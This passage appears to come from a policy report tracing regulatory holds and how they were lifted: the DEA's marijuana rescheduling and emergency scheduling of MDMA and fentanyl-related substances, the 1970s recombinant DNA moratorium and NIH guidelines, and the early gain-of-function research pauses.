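On 23 September 2026, while Julius was preparing his recommendation, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on drug scheduling. It found that the DEA had no written policies on how its staff should evaluate or schedule drugs, including how to weigh the health department's recommendations. It also found that the FDA had no written procedures for its own evaluations.

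The GAO also examined 208 substances that the DEA had acted on between 2020 and 2025. The law required a health department evaluation for 95 of them, and the DEA considered one in every case. By the end of 2025, it had made final decisions on 84, all of which matched the department's recommendations. The other 11 were still under extended temporary orders.

This record doesn't fit easily with the argument in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) that law enforcement officials have taken over scientific decisions that Congress gave to health officials. But agreement is weak evidence of who is in charge, because in earlier marijuana reviews the department agreed with the DEA while applying the DEA's own five-part test. The 84 matches also don't show whether either agency was right.

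Three of the opponents asked Julius to add the GAO report to the record, and on 29 September he stayed the case while he considered the request. They argued that an evaluation is "only as good as the process that produced it", according to his order as quoted in National Law Review's *Hurry Up and Wait* (2026). The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) reports that the FDA told the auditors it had never meant the two-part test to be the standard. That could be a damaging admission, or it could just mean that the FDA didn't intend to use the test for ordinary drugs.

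The GAO's findings are most relevant to the evidence on abuse. One of its recommendations was that the FDA write down its criteria for judging a drug's potential for abuse relative to other drugs (National Law Review, 2026). The department had made that comparison for marijuana using rankings that it admitted were inconsistent. But the GAO did not assess marijuana or say that the department's evaluation of it was wrong. If missing procedures were enough to discredit an evaluation, they would also cast doubt on the earlier ones that had kept marijuana in Schedule I.

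The government accepted the report into the record but opposed further hearings. Angell reported on 22 October that Julius had refused to reopen the testimony and had allowed only additional briefs (*DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*, 2026). Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). By late November, Julius appeared not to have issued a recommendation.

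### Which marijuana is still in Schedule I

The position in late November 2026 was as follows:

| Form of marijuana or THC | Schedule |
|---|---|
| FDA-approved medicines covered by the April rule | III |
| Marijuana covered by a state medical licence | III |
| Marijuana sold under a state recreational licence | I |
| Unlicensed plants, extracts and bulk material, including material for making approved medicines | I |
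| Synthetic THC, except in products rescheduled earlier | I |

The hold therefore depends partly on who is handling the drug. The same plant can be in Schedule III under a medical licence and in Schedule I under a recreational one. In 2018, Congress also removed hemp (cannabis with very little THC) from the legal definition of marijuana. A narrower definition of hemp returned some products to Schedule I when it took effect on 12 November 2026.

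State medical marijuana businesses must register with the DEA, which had registered more than 900 dispensaries by 16 November, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). The businesses also gained access to ordinary business tax deductions, which federal law denies to sellers of drugs in Schedules I and II.

Opponents have asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the April rule. By 9 September the court had refused to suspend it during the case (Law360, *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*). The parties proposed a schedule that would make final briefs due on 19 February 2027 (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026), so a ruling is unlikely before then.

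Medical marijuana businesses brought a separate case about how the DEA was applying the rule. On 30 October the agency gave businesses that had applied for registration on time until 29 November to stop dealing with any that had neither registered nor applied on time. The D.C. Circuit temporarily blocked that instruction on 25 November. National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026) stresses that the court's order is narrow and does not decide who is right.

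After Julius makes a recommendation on marijuana outside the two released categories, the parties can object to it. The head of the DEA then decides whether to issue a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The Act sets no deadline for the DEA decision, and this marijuana stays in Schedule I in the meantime.

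## Emergency scheduling of new drugs: MDMA and fentanyl-related substances

Marijuana's placement in Schedule I has no expiry date, so every delay has kept it there. In 1984 Congress gave the DEA a faster way to add drugs to the same schedule, intended for new drugs that spread before the ordinary procedure can deal with them. These emergency orders do expire, and the drug is removed from the schedule if nobody acts in time.

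### The emergency power and its clock

The power is in section 811(h) of title 21 of the US Code. To use it, the DEA must find that control is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The ordinary procedure requires the health department to evaluate eight factors, but an emergency order requires the DEA to consider only three, which GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) lists:

- the history and current pattern of abuse
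- the scope, duration and significance of abuse
- the risk to public health

The other five factors include the drug's effects on the body, the state of scientific knowledge about it, and its potential to cause dependence. The DEA can therefore act on reports of drug seizures and deaths before anyone has studied how the drug works.

The DEA must publish its reasons at least 30 days before a temporary order takes effect, according to a regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The FDA then checks whether anyone has approval to sell the drug as a medicine or permission to test it as one, because the emergency power doesn't cover such drugs, as Throckmorton (2021) told Congress on the FDA's behalf in *The Overdose Crisis*. The courts cannot review a temporary order, according to a summary by the website PolicyRisk, although defendants in criminal cases have had one thrown out.

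An order originally lasted one year and could be extended by six months. In 2012 Congress raised the initial term to two years and the extension to one year, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The DEA can extend an order only if it has already begun the ordinary scheduling procedure.

Some drugs placed in Schedule I by emergency order have later been released. In 1985 the DEA issued an order for benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl because their structure is similar to that of the painkiller fentanyl. It released them in 1986, after further research found no evidence that they had potential for abuse. In September 2002 it issued one for TFMPP, which dealers sold in combination with another drug as a substitute for ecstasy. The health department evaluated TFMPP and did not recommend control, and the DEA released it in March 2004, after about 18 months, the maximum the law then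 allowed.

By contrast, GAO found in 2021 that the DEA had never released a drug from Schedule I for low abuse potential after placing it there by the ordinary procedure. This comparison makes the emergency power look slightly better than it is, because drugs scheduled the ordinary way have already had a full evaluation, so there should be fewer mistakes to correct.

### MDMA, 1985 to 1988

In the early 1980s some psychotherapists gave their patients MDMA, a synthetic drug that was also becoming popular in nightclubs as ecstasy. The DEA proposed putting it in Schedule I in 1984, and a group that included the psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon obtained a hearing. Without waiting for the result, the DEA put MDMA in Schedule I by emergency order in mid-1985, citing the drug's growing use and the possibility that it damaged the brain.

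The evidence of brain damage came from rats given large, repeated doses of MDA, a related drug. This was reasonable grounds for a temporary order, since nobody had comparable results for MDMA. But the DEA was less willing to accept studies of related substances as evidence of benefit. In 1992 it excluded trials of pure THC from its assessment of marijuana.

Francis Young, the DEA administrative law judge who later heard the marijuana case, recommended Schedule III for MDMA in May 1986 after finding that it had a currently accepted medical use. The DEA's lawyers accused him of bias, according to the *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings* by MAPS, a group that campaigns for MDMA therapy. John Lawn, the head of the DEA, struck the accusation from the record but rejected Young's recommendation. His final rule placed MDMA permanently in Schedule I from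 13 November 1986.

Lawn made this decision about 16 months after the emergency order, within the 18-month limit, whereas the DEA took almost 20 years to settle NORML's marijuana petition. The expiry date got MDMA a quick decision, but it did not change the test the drug had to pass. Once the permanent rule took effect, MDMA, like marijuana, had no date for another review.

Lawn had reasoned that MDMA could have no accepted medical use because the FDA had not approved it. Grinspoon challenged this in the federal appeals court in Boston. Writing for the court in *Lester Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Coffin (1987) agreed with Grinspoon that missing FDA approval does not conclusively prove that a drug has no accepted medical use. A drug may lack approval because nobody has applied for it, and a company has little reason to pay for trials of a drug it cannot patent. The court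 sent the rule back to the DEA.

Two other appeals courts invalidated the emergency order on procedural grounds in 1987, as the Middle District of Florida recounted in *United States v. Franz* (1993).

By the end of 1987, courts had rejected both of the DEA's attempts to control MDMA. In March 1988 the DEA returned the drug to Schedule I without holding another hearing. This time Lawn relied on the eight characteristics of an accepted medicine that he would use against marijuana the following year.

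### MDMA's application to the FDA

After 1988, FDA approval was MDMA's most realistic route out of Schedule I. MAPS spent decades raising money for trials of the drug with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the company it founded, Lykos Therapeutics, applied for approval. In August 2024 the FDA refused and asked for another large trial.

Most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, so their expectations probably inflated the results by an unknown amount. Another trial could reduce this problem, for example by giving the comparison group a low dose of MDMA, but it may be impossible to disguise a drug with such obvious effects.

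The refusal left MDMA in Schedule I, 39 years after the emergency order. The case shows how long the condition for lifting a hold can go unmet when the evidence depends on a charity's fundraising. The refusal doesn't establish that the order was wrong or that MDMA therapy fails.

The health department's newer test of accepted medical use is unlikely to help MDMA much. Mikos (2024), in a law review essay, credits that test with making it possible to reschedule marijuana and considers what it means for other Schedule I drugs. The test's first part requires widespread medical experience under state programmes, which MDMA doesn't have, and the therapists who were building experience with the drug had to stop in 1985.

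### A class defined by chemical structure

Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Doctors use it for severe pain, and it is in Schedule II. Chemists can alter the molecule in many ways, and some of the resulting drugs are even more potent.

One of these relatives, acetyl fentanyl, appeared on the illegal market in 2013, and the DEA issued an emergency order for it. Between 2015 and 1 February 2018 the agency temporarily controlled 17 such substances, and it collected reports of at least 492 deaths while reviewing them (DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025)). The reports came from a limited number of places, so the true total was probably higher.

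Each order named a particular molecule, so a manufacturer could change the molecule and sell the new version until the DEA caught up. Officials compared this to a game of whack-a-mole. On 6 February 2018 the DEA tried to end the game by placing a whole class in Schedule I, including substances that nobody had yet made. The order covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes and is not already in a schedule:

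- replacing the ring at one end of the molecule with another single ring
- attaching certain chemical groups to that ring or to the short chain that holds it
- attaching certain groups to the ring in the middle
- replacing the ring on the other side with another single aromatic ring (a stable type, such as benzene)
- replacing the propionyl group, a short side branch, with another group of the same general type

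A chemist can combine these changes, so the class is very large. If each change came in just five versions, there would be 6⁵ − 1 = 7,775 possible combinations.

The definition is based on the principle that similar molecules tend to have similar effects. Health department officials told GAO that also requiring evidence of opioid activity would have left fewer harmless substances to release from control later. Congress had combined structure and activity in this way when it defined synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. The DEA objected that nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until somebody had tested it, which would have restored the delay the order was supposed to remove.

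### Did class-wide control work?

Supporters say class-wide control removed the reason to invent new versions of fentanyl. Westlake (2025) told the Senate that the creation of new fentanyl-related substances had "ground to a halt internationally".

Law enforcement reports of fentanyl relatives that the DEA had not scheduled by name fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, according to GAO. Most of this drop came from a change in which substances were counted. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had scheduled 11 of them by name, which removed their 5,065 reports from the 2018 and 2019 count. Including those reports brings the later total to 5,852, a drop of about 17%.

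The smaller figure may understate the order's effect, since the order was meant to deter new substances and those 11 were already in circulation. China also imposed class-wide controls in May 2019, so it is hard to say how much the American order contributed. GAO did not try to determine the cause.

Even if the order stopped new versions of fentanyl, it could not stop fentanyl itself, which traffickers increasingly made in Mexico. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving related substances fell. The chair of a House hearing noted that fentanyl deaths had continued to rise despite the order (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021).

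The class order also made prosecutions easier by removing the need to prove a substance's effects. Under a 1986 law, prosecutors can treat an unscheduled substance as a Schedule I drug if they prove that its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a controlled drug. That takes expert witnesses, and juries can reach different conclusions about the same substance. By December 2020, federal prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the class order.

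### What the tests found

By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class. All 15 were active opioids with a high potential for abuse.

The 15 substances were far from a random sample. Police laboratories had found them because people were selling them, and traffickers have good reason to sell the versions that work. The results show that the DEA was right about the substances on the street, but they provide little evidence about the thousands of others that fit the definition and that nobody had made.

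On 4 February 2020, two days before the order was due to expire, the DEA asked the health department to evaluate the class as a whole. The FDA concluded that it could not do so. Throckmorton gave three reasons in December 2021: the class was vast, useful data existed for fewer than 30 members, and some of the members studied did not activate the opioid receptor that makes fentanyl dangerous.

According to a letter from Senator Cory Booker's office, the DEA had identified about 44 members of the class, and the FDA had studied about 25. One of them appeared to block the opioid receptor, like naloxone, the standard antidote for an opioid overdose. The class may therefore contain a potential treatment for the problem that led to the order.

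This was the scientists' main objection. Small changes to a molecule can greatly alter its effects. Naloxone, for example, closely resembles oxycodone, an addictive painkiller. Researchers also pointed to remifentanil, which doctors use during surgery. It would have fallen into the class if the DEA had not already put it in Schedule II. The DEA had scheduled by name 31 fentanyl relatives that would otherwise have met the class definition, and five of them were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. That 16% share can't be used to estimate how many untested members have medical uses either, because drug companies had picked out those five for development.

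Human Rights Watch (2021) and other groups objected to the criminal penalties. A person could receive a long mandatory sentence for a substance with no potential for abuse, because prosecutors didn't have to show that it had any effect.

### Ten extensions

Without an evaluation of the class, the DEA could not make the order permanent. The emergency power allowed three years at most, so the order was due to end by February 2021. The DEA would then have gone back to scheduling substances one at a time.

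Congress repeatedly extended the temporary class-wide scheduling of fentanyl-related substances. The first extension, passed in February 2020, ran to May 2021, and Congress also directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, Congress had granted ten extensions by June 2025, the last of which ran to 30 September 2025. At least one added only a few weeks. In December 2021, legislators used a temporary spending bill to move the deadline from late January to 18 February 2022.

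Congress had to vote often because each extension of the order was temporary, but none of the votes depended on test results. Voting to let the order lapse would have been politically difficult during an overdose crisis, even though the 1986 law would still have covered harmful versions.

In 2019 a group of federal agencies recommended controlling the class permanently, with a fast process for removing harmless members. The administration proposed a revised version to Congress in 2021. The health department would assess a substance mainly by its effect on the opioid receptor, and would consider three other factors where evidence existed. If the substance had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedule V, the Justice Department would have to decontrol it within 90 days. If its potential for abuse fell between that of Schedule V drugs and that of drugs in Schedules I and II, it would move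 to Schedule III within the same period.

This release condition would have been much clearer than any for marijuana or MDMA. It specified the evidence required, who would assess it, and a deadline for acting on the result. It also treated the class definition as a guess about each untested substance that a laboratory could check.

### The HALT Fentanyl Act

The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025, permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, almost seven and a half years after the temporary order. It kept the same five-part chemical definition and confirmed that mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities apply to these substances.

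The Act has no fast procedure for releasing a substance. The DEA can still release one through the ordinary procedure, and Congress can do so by passing a law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). But the ordinary procedure requires an evaluation of all eight factors and a formal rule. For many members of the class, this would be their first evaluation, because Congress can schedule a drug without one. Nobody has a duty to request it, and anyone is unlikely to petition for the release of a harmless chemical that has no buyers.

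The omission is hard to justify on safety grounds. A new opioid can kill many people before anyone identifies it, so it makes sense to keep an untested member of the class off the market even if the chance of danger is modest. That reason no longer applies once tests show that a member is inactive. Releasing it would not weaken control of the others, and rival bills in Congress included a process for releasing such substances.

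The Act does more for research, and its provisions cover all Schedule I drugs, including MDMA. They apply mainly to projects that the FDA has cleared for human trials, or that the health, defence or veterans' departments conduct or fund:

- A researcher who already has a DEA registration for Schedule I or II drugs can begin 30 days after notifying the agency.
- The DEA has 45 days to register a new applicant or begin proceedings to refuse.

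Other changes apply more widely. Colleagues at an institution can work under one researcher's registration, and a registered Schedule I researcher who is already studying a drug when it is added to the schedule can continue while applying for permission.

These changes may save less time than they seem to. Between 2018 and 2020 the DEA took a median of 56 days to decide complete applications for fentanyl-related research, although one took 216. The Act doesn't remove the separate requirements of states and universities, and researchers told GAO that because of these, getting every approval for Schedule I research could take more than a year.

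The DEA has argued that class-wide control had little effect on research, and in November 2024 it cited as proof the 36 researchers registered to study the class. The figure shows that research was possible, but it doesn't count people who chose an easier subject. Some research organizations told the GAO that students and junior scientists had done so.

The class definition also does not cover dangerous opioids with different structures, but the DEA can still use its emergency power to control them. On 29 July 2026 Students for Sensible Drug Policy (2026) petitioned the agency about one opioid, SR-17018, which the group says some people use to come off other opioids. It asked for a full scientific evaluation before any control, including an assessment of what would happen to those people if they could no longer get the drug. An emergency order would let the DEA control SR-17018 first and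 take up to three years to finish the evaluation.

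## The recombinant DNA moratorium and its relaxation, 1974 to 1983

In July 1974, 11 American scientists proposed a hold on genetic engineering, their own field. A conference replaced the hold with graded safety rules seven months later, and by 1982 the US government had exempted most experiments from those rules.

### The Berg letter

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome. The cut ends stick to other DNA cut with the same enzyme, so researchers can insert a gene from a frog or a human. They put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign DNA at less than a thousandth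 of the bacterium's total DNA.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Strains of this species live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, warned that new genes might spread this way with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment:

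- **Type 1:** giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already carry, or creating combinations of resistance genes not found in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already shelved his own Type 2 experiment in 1971, after a colleague objected to putting DNA from a tumour virus into a gut bacterium. By 1974 other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of work, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

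The signers acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the hold to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition allowed scientists to end the hold without first learning whether the molecules were dangerous.

The letter also made two requests that Roger Egeberg's letter on marijuana did not. It called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the hold a review date, and it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

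### Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They still knew little about the hazards, so they relied on the second condition for lifting the moratorium. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

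The 1975 "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, showers, filtered exhaust air and bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. The statement called the placement of each experiment an "interim assignment", to be moved up or down with experience. Some experiments stayed on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes.

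Lawyers gave the scientists another reason to reach agreement. On the last evening, a panel of them told the scientists about liability for accidents and suggested that the labour secretary might end up writing their laboratory rules. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the Berg letter. Watson had called for an end to the moratorium without broad categories of restriction, and Cohen objected to voting on wording he had not seen.

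### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to an abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They applied to NIH's own laboratories and to the researchers it funded (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how they combined two kinds of protection.

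Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. It ran from P1, the standard practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment made the organisms unlikely to survive if they got out. It ran from EK1 to EK3:

- **EK1** used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA.
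- **EK2** used a weakened version. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million cells could keep the foreign DNA going in ordinary conditions.
- **EK3** used an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and put the fragments into *E. coli*. The guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because primate DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice the researcher needed one of the few P4 laboratories. The same experiment with plant DNA usually needed only P2 and EK1.

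NIH deliberately set the containment levels high at first and promised to review them at least once a year. But it had little evidence for any of them. It conceded in the draft environmental impact statement *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

### Tests of weakened bacteria and polyoma virus

Researchers weakened K-12 by making it dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and to bile acids in the gut. By January 1977 NIH had certified one weakened strain, χ1776, as EK2 when used with either of two plasmids.

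Even ordinary K-12 looked fairly safe. It could survive passage through the human gut but usually did not settle there. The plasmids that the guidelines allowed could not transfer themselves to other bacteria, and researchers usually detected no transfer under conditions resembling nature. In one test of lambda, a virus also used to carry DNA into *E. coli*, a person swallowed about 100 billion virus particles and none were found in the faeces.

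In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. They were partly reinterpreting old evidence, since two British scientists had presented data at Asilomar showing that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during these years, recalls that participants at Asilomar had too little time to absorb such arguments.

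NIH scientists tested a more alarming possibility, that bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal. They used polyoma, which infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. They put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice with polyoma.

That result would mean little if the DNA could not cause infection anyway. For comparison, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) gave animals viral DNA without bacteria, as reported in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA infected mice, though 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than the intact virus. The typical infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Animals that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected.

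The injections showed that the DNA worked and that the mice could catch the virus, so the tests could have detected a danger. The feeding result was also relevant to laboratory accidents, where a worker might swallow bacteria, but all of these tests involved only one virus.

The Berg letter had asked scientists to postpone Type 2 experiments, which included putting polyoma DNA into *E. coli*. A complete halt would have ruled this experiment out, but the 1976 guidelines permitted it in a maximum-containment laboratory (P4) with a weakened bacterial host (EK2). Scientists could therefore use the restricted technique to find out whether the restriction was necessary. The US health secretary rejected a similar arrangement for THC in 1979.

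### How the rules came down

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had created in response to the Berg letter, reviewed the rules and recommended changes. Talbot, an NIH official, and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describe the main revisions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and no controls on those NIH considered least hazardous |
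| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and less reporting to NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for experiments with more kinds of host |
| July 1981 | Exemption for experiments with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Rules still mandatory for NIH-funded institutions, with prior review of certain experiments |

About 80% of studies used E. coli K-12, so the 1981 exemption covered most of the research. In five years, the monkey experiment had gone from requiring the highest physical containment to being exempt.

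The 1978 revision also made further changes easier. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and the NIH director made the final decision. After the 1978 revision, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months.

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary and ending all penalties for breaking them. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory.

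The remaining controls covered the experiments most like Type 1 in the Berg letter. Even the committee's draft of voluntary guidelines had warned against giving organisms toxin genes or new drug resistance. Scientists could say exactly how such experiments would cause harm, but they could only guess at the danger from a random piece of monkey DNA.

In 1983 some experiments still needed approval from a local biosafety committee, and a few also needed NIH approval. The committees had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) replaced all earlier versions and had no expiry date. Local committees still review recombinant DNA research at American universities.

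### Did science settle the question?

The usual explanation for the relaxation is that research showed the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. This is largely right for K-12, because several kinds of evidence agreed, but the timing doesn't fit a simple sequence in which scientists did the studies and NIH then lifted the controls.

The complete halt on Type 1 and Type 2 experiments ended in 1975, when the hazards were about as uncertain as before. NIH made the first major revision of its rules in December 1978, before the polyoma results were published, and didn't propose a plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979. Some officials probably knew the polyoma results early, since one of the researchers, Wallace Rowe, was on the original advisory committee. But NIH began loosening the rules based on expert judgement and a few years of experience, before much of the planned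 research was done.

The absence of accidents also supported relaxing the restrictions, but it was weaker evidence in 1978 than later. American researchers had completed more than 250 investigations by then. If one investigation in 100 caused a visible accident, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 250. If the rate were one in 10,000, a clean record would be almost certain. By 1983, when thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm, the record was much more reassuring. But much of the early work took place under strict containment, so the precautions partly explain its clean record.

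A less flattering explanation for the relaxation is that the scientists who wrote the rules wanted to get back to work. Berg chose the Asilomar guests, and the advisory committee's original 14 members were all scientists. Scientists also had the skill and incentive to produce the evidence for relaxing the rules, while no comparable group existed for the marijuana plant.

Scientists' self-interest probably sped up the relaxation, but people outside the field reached similar conclusions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.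 The largest exemptions came after NIH expanded its committee in December 1978 to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health.

Researchers obeyed the guidelines because NIH controlled funding. This control also made the rules easy to change, since NIH could enforce them through its grants without a new law. Herzog and Parson explain that NIH chose not to issue them as binding regulations partly to keep them flexible. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed and fixed the containment levels in law, each revision might have needed another act of Congress. NIH could also have used its control of funding to tighten the rules, so that control does not explain why NIH relaxed them.

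Commercial interest grew at the same time. NIH was already analysing patents in November 1977, in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). In June 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and by 1983 bacteria were producing human insulin and growth hormone. Greater benefits raise the break-even probability, which favours looser rules. But there is little direct evidence that companies drove the revisions. The guidelines did not legally bind privately funded work, but Herzog and Parson report that most biotechnology firms followed them to show prudence and avoid stricter laws.

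NIH therefore probably loosened the controls mainly because of the evidence on K-12. The change was quick because scientists wanted to resume their research and NIH had a simple procedure for revising the rules. The same procedure could have tightened the rules if the tests had found a serious danger.

### What the tests left out

The tests were narrow. Evidence that K-12 is harmless doesn't show that every other host is, or that it is safe to modify dangerous viruses, a separate line of research that the US government later paused. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues had noted how little anyone knew about the survival of laboratory bacteria in the wild, a subject molecular biologists did not usually study. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, regretted the absence of ecologists with a global view.

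Other critics objected to which questions were being considered. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the Asilomar participants an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The public later gained some say through hearings and lay committee members, but the guidelines remained mainly a system for preventing accidents, and their containment levels did not help decide whether anyone should alter human genes.

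They did not address deliberate misuse either. In June 1982 the advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided against it because the international convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined that convention and was secretly violating it, as Russia admitted in 1992. A condition on American research grants would not have stopped the Soviet programme, and experiments on the safety of K-12 could not have revealed it.

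## The pauses on gain-of-function research, 2014 and 2025

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that might create flu viruses capable of starting a pandemic, and it commissioned a risk assessment. Scientists could test whether K-12 bacteria were dangerous by feeding them to animals and people, but nobody can ethically test whether a laboratory-made flu virus would start a pandemic, so the assessment had to rely on models and accident records. The government began a second pause in May 2025, this time to wait for a new policy.

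### What counts as gain of function

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. The U.S. Government (2014) applied the term to "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". Taken literally, this definition includes engineering a bacterium to make insulin.

In the disputed experiments, researchers make dangerous germs more dangerous. They want to learn which genetic changes would let an animal virus spread among people, so that health agencies can watch for those changes in nature. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) gives the example of H5N1 bird flu, which passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997 but showed no sign of spreading from person to person. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, proposed the term "gain-of-function research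 of concern" for the small share of experiments that could produce a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen.

Even this narrower category is hard to apply, because someone must classify an experiment before anyone knows its result. A change can also make a virus more dangerous to one species and less dangerous to another, as may happen when researchers adapt a human virus to mice. The government has drawn the boundary differently each time:

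| Measure | Organisms | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of October 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More severe disease, or easier spread, in mammals by the respiratory route |
| Review framework of 2017 | Pathogens with pandemic potential | Greater transmissibility or virulence |
| NIH notice of June 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Greater transmissibility or ability to cause disease |
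| Policy of July 2026 | Microbes and toxins that can harm people, animals, plants, food, materials or natural resources | Seven outcomes, including drug resistance and a wider range of hosts |

### The pause of October 2014

The dispute began with two experiments that made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The experiments made headlines in 2012 and led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

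None of these accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they showed that well-funded government laboratories made serious mistakes, which was relevant to estimating how often an enhanced virus might escape.

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new funds for studies reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. According to Instrument Business Outlook, the government also asked researchers who already had public or private funding for such studies to stop voluntarily, and the pause did not cover work on naturally occurring strains. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, which also reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed.

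The pause initially stopped 21 projects. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually exempted 10 of the 21, so almost half of the projects went ahead before the government had finished assessing the risks.

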